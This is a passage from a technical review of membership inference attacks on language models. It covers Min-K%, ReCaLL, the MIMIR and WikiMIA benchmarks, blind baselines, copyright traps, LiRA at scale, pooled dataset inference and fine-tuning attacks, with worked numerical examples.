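| Probability of the correct answer | 0.611 (3.0%) | 0.587 (3.7%) |

Three of the attacks almost stopped working on the larger model, but the estimated-loss attack identified twice as many members as it had on the smaller one. An operator who tested only the other three would wrongly conclude that the larger model was safe.

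Other experiments suggest the opposite. He and colleagues found Llama 4 and GPT-OSS more vulnerable than older models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on documents, the smallest model, Gemma 2 with two billion weights, had the lowest AUC on all three collections. Its AUC was between 0.757 and 0.836, compared with 0.893 to 0.991 for Phi-4, though these models differ in much more than size. The attacks also rely on different model behaviour. Duan and colleagues' score depends on the model being less sure of new texts, a weakness that better models tend to lose. The attacks on recommenders and document databases depend on the model using what is in its context, which operators want it to do well.

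## Detecting pre-training data: apparent success and its undoing, 2023–2024

Pre-training data is harder to detect than fine-tuning data, which a model is usually trained on several times, or a prompt, which it processes again at every query. Training a reference model is also too expensive. Even so, several papers from late 2023 to mid-2024 reported AUCs between 0.7 and 0.9 on pre-trained models without training one. Other groups soon found that the tests used in these papers could not distinguish memorized text from old text.

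### Scoring only the least likely words

An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, such as an unfamiliar name. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that a text from the training data is less likely to contain such words. Their attack, Min-K% Prob, therefore ignores the easy words. It takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

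Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over the E least likely tokens. A high score points to a member. After a small search they fixed k at 20.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to a ten-token sentence:

| | The | council | met | on | Tuesday | to | vote | on | the | budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
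| Logarithm | −2.30 | −4.61 | −2.41 | −1.61 | −1.90 | −1.20 | −2.12 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −3.00 |

With k = 20, only "council" and "budget" count, and the score is −3.80. The average over all ten tokens is −2.03. If training on the sentence had raised the probability of "council" to 0.02 and "budget" to 0.08 and left the others unchanged, the full average would rise by 0.12 and the Min-K% score by 0.58. The bigger shift does not guarantee a better attack, because a score based on two words also varies more from text to text. Easy text also remains a problem, since *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words.

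To test the attack, Shi and colleagues needed texts whose membership they knew, for models whose developers had not released their training data, so they chose texts by date. The members in their benchmark, WikiMIA, are 394 Wikipedia event pages created before 2017, which most later models will have been trained on. The non-members are 394 event pages created after 1 January 2023, which a model trained before then cannot have seen. The excerpts come in lengths from 32 to 256 tokens, each with a version paraphrased by ChatGPT.

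Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models with 2.8 to 66 billion parameters, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss attack and 0.65 for the neighbourhood attack. Larger models and longer excerpts gave higher AUCs, which Shi and colleagues attributed to memorization.

Shi and colleagues also applied the attack to GPT-3. It achieved an AUC of 0.88 in distinguishing excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized from excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023. They used these excerpts to set a threshold, then applied it to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in Books3, a collection within the Pile. In nearly 90% of the books, the attack flagged more than half the excerpts as training data. They called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had been trained on copyrighted books from the collection.

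### Higher scores on the same benchmark

A token can have a low probability because the model expected something else, or because many continuations were plausible. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, argued that training tends to turn the actual token into a peak, more probable than most alternatives at that position. They therefore replace each token's log-probability with a standardized version:

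z = (log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) − μ) / σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities. The attack then averages the lowest k% of these values.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of ten tokens might give the actual next token a probability of 0.2. If the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the most likely and z is 2.0. If one other token has a probability of 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1 equally, z is −0.5. Min-K% would treat the two cases alike. The standardized score requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which are not usually available for closed commercial models.

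Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, instead measured how a text's log-likelihood LL, its average log-probability per token, changes after a prefix P made of known non-members:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x).

ReCaLL is based on the expectation that unfamiliar context disturbs the model's predictions more on a memorized text. If the prefix lowers a member's log-likelihood from −2.0 to −2.4, the ratio is 1.2, while a non-member that stays at −2.5 has a ratio of 1.0. Averaged over six models, ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.91 on WikiMIA, depending on excerpt length, compared with 0.75 to 0.76 for Min-K%++ and 0.68 to 0.71 for Min-K%.

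The test setup gave ReCaLL some advantage. Xie and colleagues built the prefix from non-member texts in the benchmark itself and reported the best result among prefixes of one to twelve examples. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) notes that building the prefix this way assumes the attacker already has true non-members. On WikiMIA, the prefix consists of event pages from 2023 onwards. Such a prefix could make another recent page easier to predict regardless of what the model trained on, although Xie and colleagues reported comparable results with machine-written prefixes.

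### Members and non-members from the same source

The Pile's developers had held back part of the dataset as a test set, and the Pythia models, a family that differ mainly in size, were trained only on the rest. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) could therefore take members from the training set and non-members from the test set without relying on dates. They did this for seven kinds of text and for the Pile as a whole, and released the texts and five attacks as a benchmark called MIMIR.

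Except on computer code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model with 160 million to 12 billion weights. On the Pile as a whole, the AUC for the largest model was 0.513 with plain loss, 0.521 with Min-K% and 0.558 with an attack that used an existing model as the reference. That reference model was the best of several tested, and most of the others did poorly, perhaps because models trained on web text share much of their training data.

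Xie and colleagues tested their attacks on both benchmarks. The table gives AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Wikipedia text from both.

| Attack | WikiMIA (128 tokens) | MIMIR (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.650 | 0.528 |
| Compared with zlib | 0.678 | 0.536 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.675 | 0.532 |
| Reference model | 0.651 | 0.603 |
| Min-K% | 0.695 | 0.532 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.697 | 0.576 |
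| ReCaLL | 0.926 | 0.540 |

The attack that performed best on WikiMIA lost almost all of its advantage. The reference attack lost the least, though it used different reference models in the two tests.

Model size had only a small effect once members and non-members came from the same source. The AUC of the reference attack on the whole Pile rose from 0.511 for a model with 160 million parameters to 0.558 for one with 12 billion. It did not rise on mathematics problems. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the AUC, as Kandpal and colleagues had found.

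### One reading and a blurred boundary

Duan, Suri and colleagues gave two reasons for the poor results. One was that the models were trained for about one pass over an enormous dataset. To test this, they attacked saved versions of the models from different points in training, using text from the 100 most recent updates as members so that the model had little time to forget it. The AUC began near 0.5, rose sharply over a few thousand updates, and then declined as training continued. The exception was a model with 2.8 billion weights, for which the AUC stayed near chance throughout. They suspected that a model overfits early, when it has been trained on little text for its size, and generalizes better later. In a separate set of models trained on parts of C4 for different numbers of passes, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

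The other reason was that non-members overlapped with the training data. In an average non-member from Wikipedia, about a third of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data (the paper gives 32.5% in one place and 39.3% in another). For computer code, the figure was 76.9%. Keeping only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less raised the AUC of the loss attack from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on medical papers.

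The second experiment is harder to interpret than the first. Duan, Suri and colleagues warned that the filter selects the non-members least like the training data. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) later trained a classifier to distinguish members from non-members in the filtered texts using word counts alone, without any language model. It had an AUC of 0.783 on medical papers, so the loss attack's 0.780 need not reflect membership at all. On Wikipedia it reached only 0.580, which makes a real membership effect more plausible there. Even with MIMIR's lighter filter, which removes texts that share more than 80% of their 13-grams with the training data, the classifier distinguished members from non-members in code with an AUC of 0.68. This probably explains why code was the one exception to the near-chance results.

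Small edits to training texts made the loss attack less likely to flag them than texts the model had never seen. Duan, Suri and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with similar ones and set the attack's threshold to flag 10% of non-members. It flagged only about 2.5% of the edited members.

### What dates alone can do

To measure how much a difference in dates affects the AUC, Duan, Suri and colleagues again took Wikipedia members from the Pile but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table gives the AUC for the largest model, which was trained on Wikipedia text from before March 2020.

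| Attack | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model and the source of the members had not changed, so the increase came from the newer non-members. Later articles mention people, events and terms that did not exist when the model was trained, and only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences appeared in its training data. On research preprints, the AUC generally rose as the time gap grew.

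Plain loss already had an AUC of 0.643 on the smallest model, which has 160 million weights. The reference attack's AUC rose from 0.602 on that model to 0.796 on the largest, a much steeper increase than on text from the same period. An increase in AUC with model size on WikiMIA is therefore not good evidence that larger models memorize more. Duan, Suri and colleagues could not recreate the earlier experiments exactly and left open whether dates explained all of the difference.

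### Guessing without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, asked how well someone could do on these benchmarks without querying a model. They used three simple methods:

- **Dates.** Find every date in a text and call it a member if the latest falls before a cut-off.
- **Word counts.** Train a classifier on the words in 80% of the texts and test it on the rest.
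- **Telltale phrases.** Pick words or short phrases that are much more common in members, and call any new text that contains one a member.

They beat the best published result they found for each of the eight datasets they examined, one of which was made up of captioned images. The table lists five of the text datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
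| WikiMIA | Members caught at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books tested on GPT-3 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints, all years against one month | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

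On WikiMIA, checking dates caught 52.3% of members, more than the best attack, Min-K%++. For preprints from all years, the blind method flagged papers as members if they cited nothing from 2022 or later, and it had no false positives. Even adjacent months differed. Preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from the template of a conference with a March submission deadline.

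Attempts to match members and non-members did not reliably help. In the Gutenberg dataset, researchers had chosen books for both groups with similar publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. In their review, Meeus and colleagues still separated the full books almost perfectly by word counts, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its files. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was 0.89. The remaining clues included old spellings and racial slurs, which were less common in the books added later. On WikiMIA, their classifier reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for ReCaLL, and relied mainly on mentions of years.

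When a blind method beats an attack, the attack's score is no evidence that it detects membership, although it may still do so. Comparing two attacks on such a benchmark may only show which is better at recognizing old text. The review found at least ten new attacks that researchers had evaluated in this way. Other researchers had used the same datasets to judge whether watermarks protect training data, or whether a model had really unlearned a text.

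Meeus and colleagues then ran eleven attacks on six kinds of text in MIMIR, excluding code. Every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54, and the newer methods did no better than the old ones. They preferred to test attacks on random splits, like MIMIR's lightly filtered version, or on random text inserted into training data. For models without either, they suggested comparing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off.

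WikiMIA is still in use. *Gap-K%* (2026), a method related to Min-K%, reports results on both WikiMIA and MIMIR. In *OLMo-Detect*, members and non-members match in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. The best attacks on it averaged an AUC of 0.68 in 2026.

### Why a high score is not proof

Even a better benchmark would not show a court how often an attack wrongly identifies a text as part of a particular developer's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that this rate depends on how often a training run without the text would still produce a model on which the test flags it.

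The false-positive rate for a text x is how often a test would flag x across models trained without it. An outsider has only one finished model, so investigators usually run the test on other texts that cannot have been in its training data and measure how often those are flagged. These two rates can be very different. Suppose that without training on x, a model's loss on x is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on any other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its measured false-positive rate is zero, but it would wrongly indicate that the developer trained on x in half of those runs.

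Other texts can stand in for repeated training runs if x was drawn at random from the same pool as those texts, and if the draw had no other influence on the model. Real texts rarely meet both conditions. Articles from just before and after a training cut-off may be similar enough, but comparing them reveals nothing about older articles. The official cut-off may also be wrong, or the developer may have copied the site a year earlier, so that none of the supposed members were in the training data.

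An author might instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts, as Maini and colleagues had proposed. Final versions are usually more polished, so a model may give them a lower loss even if it wasn't trained on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues also raise a problem that would remain if the drafts were equally good. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web without her books would still give the Harry Potter version a lower loss, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction written about Harry Potter after the books were published.

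Zhang, Das and colleagues therefore recommend that owners create the random draw themselves. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, it would compute the model's loss on the article's number and on all the other numbers it might have drawn, and rank them from lowest to highest. If the site drew the number from a set 𝒳 and accuses the developer only when it ranks among the first k, then

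false-positive rate ≤ k / |𝒳|.

The proof starts from the fact that, in any given model, at most k of the possible numbers can rank among the first k. If the model did not train on the article's number and nothing else in its data depended on that number, the chance that the site drew one of those k is at most k/|𝒳|. With a billion possible numbers, requiring a rank within the first ten million keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1%, without retraining the model. The number must be meaningless and preferably hidden from readers, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

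### How often planted text has to appear

A low false-positive rate is useful only if the model learns the planted text well enough for the test to detect it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* using CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. Before training, they used Llama 2 to generate random sequences, called traps, and inserted each one into a different public-domain book between 1 and 1,000 times. For non-members, they generated other sequences in the same way and kept them out of the training data.

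The best attack divided the model's loss on a sequence by Llama 2's loss. The table gives its AUC.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

CroissantLLM was trained on the books twice, so 1,000 copies amounted to about 2,000 exposures. Ordinary text was no easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.492 when Meeus and colleagues repeated a real 50-token excerpt from a book 100 times. For 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

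The newer attacks did not help here either. When the group ran them for its review on the traps with 1,000 copies, ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.591 and Min-K%++ 0.599, compared with 0.592 for plain loss. The ratio to Llama 2 reached 0.704, but it may have had an unfair advantage because Llama 2 wrote the traps.

Even an AUC of 0.748 is far from enough to prove that a model was trained on a single trap. It means that a planted sequence outranks about 75% of the alternatives on average, while a false-positive rate of 1% requires it to outrank 99%. An owner would need a stronger signal or the combined evidence of many different traps.

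A novelist can't put 100 tokens of near-gibberish into a book 1,000 times, but a website can hide them in the code of its pages. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web crawler picked up a trap hidden this way. Exact repetition also makes traps easy to remove, although Meeus and colleagues argued that most developers look for duplicate documents rather than duplicate passages. Shilov and colleagues proposed planting slightly different versions of one trap, which keep much of the effect of exact copies.

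## Strong attacks and pooled evidence on pre-trained models, 2024–2025

Once researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, most attacks on pre-trained models did little better than guessing. The attacks may have been too weak, since none used reference models trained for the purpose. Another possibility, which Duan, Suri and colleagues suspected, is that a single pass over an enormous dataset leaves too little trace of any one text. This is consistent with a theorem that Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) cite in *LLM Dataset Inference*, which shows that in a simplified model, attacks get closer to guessing as the training set grows. The research group SAFR AI, in *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, also found that existing attacks performed poorly, and asked whether strong attacks on language models were possible at all.

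### The likelihood ratio attack at scale

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the retitled version of their earlier paper, Hayes and colleagues tested this with LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. LiRA compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models trained with and without that text. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web pages from C4. Most attacks used 128 reference models, about half of them trained on any given text. Unlike an outsider, the experimenters could give the reference models the same design, training recipe and data source as the target, and they knew the true members, so they could set the false-positive rate exactly.

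They sized most training sets by the "Chinchilla" rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per weight as the best use of a fixed amount of computing. A model with 140 million weights therefore trained on 2.8 billion tokens, or about 7 million texts. When models made one pass over training sets of this size, LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.592 for the model with 10 million weights, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.553 for 1 billion.

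Both explanations were partly right. Pre-training does leave a signal that weaker attacks had mostly missed, but the signal is small even for an attacker with every advantage. The number of reference models makes a large difference to LiRA, whose AUC on the 140-million-weight model rose from 0.594 with four reference models trained on each text to 0.678 with 64. RMIA, designed to need fewer reference models, rose from 0.643 to 0.658. RMIA needs a large set of comparison texts to work at low false-positive rates, because its score is a share of those texts. It needs at least 10,000 of them for a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

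Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for weaker attacks. That is reasonable for attacks that use only the average loss, but an attack that uses more of the model's output could in principle do better, because LiRA is the best possible test only for the number it uses. The experiments also don't show how well attacks work on much larger models trained on far more text per weight, such as the largest OLMo 2 model, which was trained on about 190 tokens per weight, more than nine times the Chinchilla amount.

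### Passes, data and model size

The AUC did not rise steadily with model size when the data grew in proportion. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, and LiRA identified more members as model size increased, at each false-positive rate they tested. At about 400 tokens per text, the 10-million-weight model had about 330 tokens per weight and the 1-billion-weight model about 3, so the larger models had much more capacity relative to their data. The Pythia models also share one training set, which may be why Duan, Suri and colleagues found that AUC increased slightly with size.

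Capacity relative to data does not fully explain leakage. When Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-weight models on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million and was below 0.7 at both extremes. If only spare capacity mattered, the smallest dataset should have leaked most. But a model that makes one pass over 50,000 texts gets few updates and may learn too little from any of them.

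Repeated passes had a much clearer effect. For a 140-million-weight model trained on 7 million texts, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. With about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and LiRA was almost perfect by the thirteenth. These are extreme cases, but two passes can matter even when total training stays the same. Two passes over half a dataset gave an AUC of 0.744, against 0.620 for one pass over all of it.

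Despite the increase in AUC, LiRA identified slightly fewer members at the lowest false-positive rates after the second pass of the two-pass run than after the first. The second pass would therefore not have helped an investigator who needs near-certainty about a single text.

Duplicates within the dataset made almost no difference to the AUC, which was 0.683 for a model trained on C4 and 0.680 for one trained on a deduplicated version. This is consistent with the effect of repeated passes, because a second pass repeats every text, while deduplication removed only about 4% of the texts. The AUC also averages over all members, so it reveals little about the few with hundreds of copies.

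The one-pass AUC of 0.573 and the earlier 0.678 come from models of the same size trained on the same number of texts. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap to different learning rates and to variation between runs. This gap is about as large as many of the differences between model sizes, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

### Late texts, long texts and unstable verdicts

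For most of a training run, LiRA performed close to random guessing on the texts the model was then reading. Texts read near the end of training were easier to identify, as expected if the model gradually forgets earlier ones. The most exposed members also tended to be longer and contained more rare words and more tokens that the model's vocabulary did not cover.

The order in which a model sees its training texts is partly random, so whether an attack identifies a particular text as a member may also depend on chance. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order. They attacked every copy using the same 128 reference models. The AUC hardly varied (mean 0.752, standard deviation 0.007), but the attack's decisions on many individual texts changed from copy to copy.

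They measured this instability with the flip rate, the chance that two of the copies lead to different verdicts on the same text. If the attack flags a text in a share θ of the copies, then

flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ).

The flip rate is zero for a text that the attack always or never flags, and 0.5 for one that it flags half the time. Hayes and colleagues called a verdict a coin flip if they could not statistically distinguish the probability of a flag from one half, which meant 52 to 75 flags in 127 copies.

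At a 2% false-positive rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were coin flips. For 39.8% of members, the flip rate was at least 0.4, meaning the attack flagged them in roughly 28% to 72% of the copies. The corresponding figures for non-members were 0.03% and 0.2%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 15% of the correct identifications were still coin flips.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict of this kind is a matter of luck, though it still carries some information. Suppose the attack flags a text in half of the training runs that include it and in 2% of those that don't. A flag then multiplies the odds of membership by 25, while the absence of a flag only cuts them roughly in half, so it is weak evidence that the text was not in the training data. Anyone who uses a flag to claim that a text was in the training data faces the problem that Zhang, Das and colleagues raised,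 because the 2% is an average over many non-members and the rate for the disputed text may be different.

### Membership without extraction

Memorization studies often treat successful membership inference and successful extraction as signs of the same thing. Hayes and colleagues tested whether both succeed on the same texts. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

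Of the 1,000 texts, 713 were members, compared with the 500 expected from guessing. The highest probability of an exact continuation was about 0.0067. For most texts, both members and non-members, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³, so the model would practically never generate the exact continuation.

A text can be detectable as a member and still be impossible to extract. For example, a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ over 50 tokens corresponds to a loss of about 2.0 per token. If training had lowered the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the continuation would have become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. Comparison with reference models could reveal that change, but the continuation would still be far too improbable for anyone to see the model write it. Extraction depends on the final probability, while membership inference depends on how much training changed it. A failed extraction test is therefore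 poor evidence that a text was not in the training data, and a successful membership attack does not show that the model can reproduce the text.

### Following the loss along a text

LiRA reduces each text to one average loss, which discards the order of the token losses. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) tried to use that order in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. Their attack, CAMIA, needs the loss on each token but no reference model. It is based on the idea that a model relies on memory most when the preceding words leave the next one uncertain.

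Consider two five-token texts, both with an average loss of 3.0:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Second text | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.1 |

CAMIA fits a straight line to the token losses in each sequence and treats a steeper fall as a sign of membership, on the theory that a text from the training data becomes more familiar as the model processes more of it. In one pair of web pages that the plain loss attack cannot separate, the loss of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model fell by 0.016 per token on the member and 0.001 on the non-member. Loss tends to fall on any text as context accumulates, so the slope is informative only when compared with the slopes of other texts.

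CAMIA combines several measurements of this kind. One is the average loss over the opening of the text, because Chang and colleagues found that members and non-members differed over the first 100 tokens but were similar over the last 100. Others measure how much the loss fluctuates and whether it has outliers. The attack also corrects for repetitive text by dividing the loss by token diversity, which is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total. If two 200-token texts both have a loss of 1.0, but one has 50 distinct tokens and the other 150, their corrected losses are 4.0 and 1.33. The attack therefore rates the more varied text as more likely to be a member, much as the comparison with zlib does.

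CAMIA outperformed the earlier attacks that Chang and colleagues tested on MIMIR, the benchmark built from the Pile's training and test sets. Against a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, it identified 23.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 12.2% for Min-K% and 6.7% for plain loss. For research preprints, it identified about three times as many members as earlier attacks.

These gains are hard to interpret as evidence of membership. Even the plain loss attack identified over six times as many members as guessing would, which is surprising for a tiny model trained on so much text. On computer code, it identified 45.9% of the members for a 2.8-billion-weight model, and dividing by token diversity raised this to 69.8%. But token diversity depends only on the text, so if the members happen to be less repetitive than the non-members, the correction would improve the score even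 if the model had memorized nothing. Meeus and colleagues had shown that word counts alone could partly separate members from non-members in MIMIR's code. A test on randomly inserted text would show how much of CAMIA's improvement comes from training.

### Pooling many weak scores

An author or publisher usually has more than one text, and pooling their scores can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for members and non-members. Averaging n independent scores keeps the gap between the two means but divides the spread by √n, so

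AUC for n texts = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC for one text)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If one paragraph gives an AUC of 0.55, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126. With 100 paragraphs this becomes 1.26, and Φ(1.26) is about 0.90. The table gives other cases.

| AUC for one paragraph | 10 paragraphs | 100 paragraphs | 1,000 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
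| 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |

Paragraphs by the same author are rarely independent, because they share a style and a subject that make them all easier or harder to predict. Even a correlation of 0.05 between scores would reduce the AUC for 100 paragraphs from 0.90 to about 0.70, and more paragraphs could not raise it above about 0.71.

Maini and colleagues built a test on this principle, called dataset inference. It asks whether a model trained on a whole collection, such as an author's books. The author supplies the suspect texts and a comparison set of similar texts that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A neutral arbiter with access to the model's losses then carries out these steps:

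1. Split the suspect and comparison texts into halves, A and B.
2. Run many membership attacks on the A texts and record all the scores.
3. Train a simple linear model to tell the suspect A texts from the comparison A texts by their scores. This gives more weight to attacks that work on this kind of writing.
4. Use the linear model to give each B text a single score.
5. Apply a t-test to see whether the average scores of the two B groups differ by more than chance would explain.

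Step 3 matters because Maini and colleagues found that no single attack worked on all 20 kinds of text they tested. The split matters because a model given enough scores will always pick up some accidental difference in the texts it learns from, and that difference should disappear in the B texts.

They tested the method on Pythia models by comparing texts from the Pile's training set with its held-out texts. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for every kind of text. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike, so a cut-off of 0.1 is lenient and would result in false accusations against one innocent developer in ten. When both groups came from the held-out texts, the p-value was always above 0.5. An exactly calibrated test should give values below 0.5 about half the time in such comparisons, so this test is probably conservative.

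### From sentences to collections

The p-values do not show how often the method would classify a collection correctly. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) therefore adapted the method in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* to produce an AUC for texts of different lengths. They divided each text into paragraphs that fit the model's context window, combined ten attack scores for each paragraph, and compared the results with those for known non-members. They trained their linear model on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, which is more labelled data than Maini and colleagues' arbiter would have. The table gives the AUC for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

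| Unit tested | Research preprints | Hacker News discussions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the AUC for preprint paragraphs as 0.557. Pooling worked best on preprints because they are long, averaging about 14,000 tokens, and so contain many paragraphs. It failed when documents had only about three paragraphs, or when the paragraph AUC was too close to 0.5. On computer code, where the paragraph AUC was 0.494, the AUC for collections of 500 documents was only 0.497.

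For collections of preprints, the AUC again rose with model size, from 0.718 with 2.8 billion weights to 0.943 with 6.9 billion. Both models were trained on the same data, so this agrees with the fixed-data experiment by Hayes and colleagues. Pooling also worked better after further training. When Puerto and colleagues trained the smaller Pythia model for four more passes on a set of Wikipedia articles, the AUC was still only 0.577 for paragraphs but reached 0.997 for collections of 500 articles.

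The results for collections are less certain than they look. The Pile holds only about 4,800 non-member preprints, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections from them. Any chance difference between the available members and non-members therefore recurs across collections. If two pools of 4,800 documents differ only by chance, the AUC for collections of 500 would typically be about 0.13 above or below 0.50. The 0.943 for preprints is far too high for chance to explain, but chance could easily explain the 0.551 for court opinions. The Hacker News result had a standard deviation of 0.34 between runs, so it is almost uninformative.

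### Pooling also amplifies a distribution shift

The formula for pooling applies to any difference between two groups of texts, whether or not training caused it. Suppose the suspect texts are slightly more polished than the comparison texts, and this alone gives an AUC of 0.51 for one paragraph. Nobody would notice a bias this small when testing single paragraphs. Pooling 1,000 independent paragraphs would raise the AUC to 0.79, and pooling 10,000 would raise it above 0.99, even if the developer had trained on none of them.

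Maini and colleagues showed how large such a bias can be. They replaced the members in WikiMIA, the benchmark that separates Wikipedia pages by date, with older Wikipedia text held out from the Pile. The Pythia models had trained on neither group, yet Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of about 0.7. By the same formula, pooling ten independent texts from each group would raise the AUC to 0.95. The t-test in dataset inference does not protect against this bias, because it tests for a difference between the two groups, whatever its cause.

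Dataset inference therefore depends on a comparison set that matches the suspect texts almost exactly, and the match has to get closer as the number of texts grows. The Pile's random split provides such a set, but an author's drafts usually do not. Puerto and colleagues suggest using material that data owners filtered out while cleaning their collections, but the owners presumably removed it because it was different. Puerto and colleagues also argue, contrary to Zhang, Das and colleagues, that pooled attacks on fine-tuned models could be strong evidence in court. Their experiments support this only when the claimant has non-members as well matched as theirs. A publisher could create such a set by finishing a batch of articles and choosing at random which ones to publish, but the rest would have to stay unpublished.

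## Fine-tuning measured again with better attacks, 2025–2026

Until 2024, most attacks on fine-tuned models scored each text by a single average, such as the average drop in loss from the base model to the fine-tuned one, which doesn't show which tokens' losses changed. In 2025 and 2026, several groups examined individual tokens, or estimated how much a model could still learn from a text, and identified many more members. Their results cast doubt on earlier findings that LoRA leaks almost nothing and that prompts leak more than fine-tuning.

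### Tokens the model still gets wrong

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, describe an attack called EZ-MIA, where "EZ" stands for "error zone". The attacker needs token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and from its public base model, and runs the text once through each:

1. Find every token that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, meaning that it gives some other token a higher probability.
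2. For each of these tokens, subtract the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's. A positive difference means that fine-tuning made the token more likely.
3. Add up the positive differences to get P, and the sizes of the negative ones to get N.
4. Call the text a member if P / N is above a threshold.

If the fine-tuned model gets three tokens wrong, with differences of +0.6, +0.4 and −0.2, then P is 1.0, N is 0.2 and the score is 5. Texts full of rare words tend to have larger differences in both directions. If all three differences were ten times as large, their sum would rise from 0.8 to 8, but the score would still be 5.

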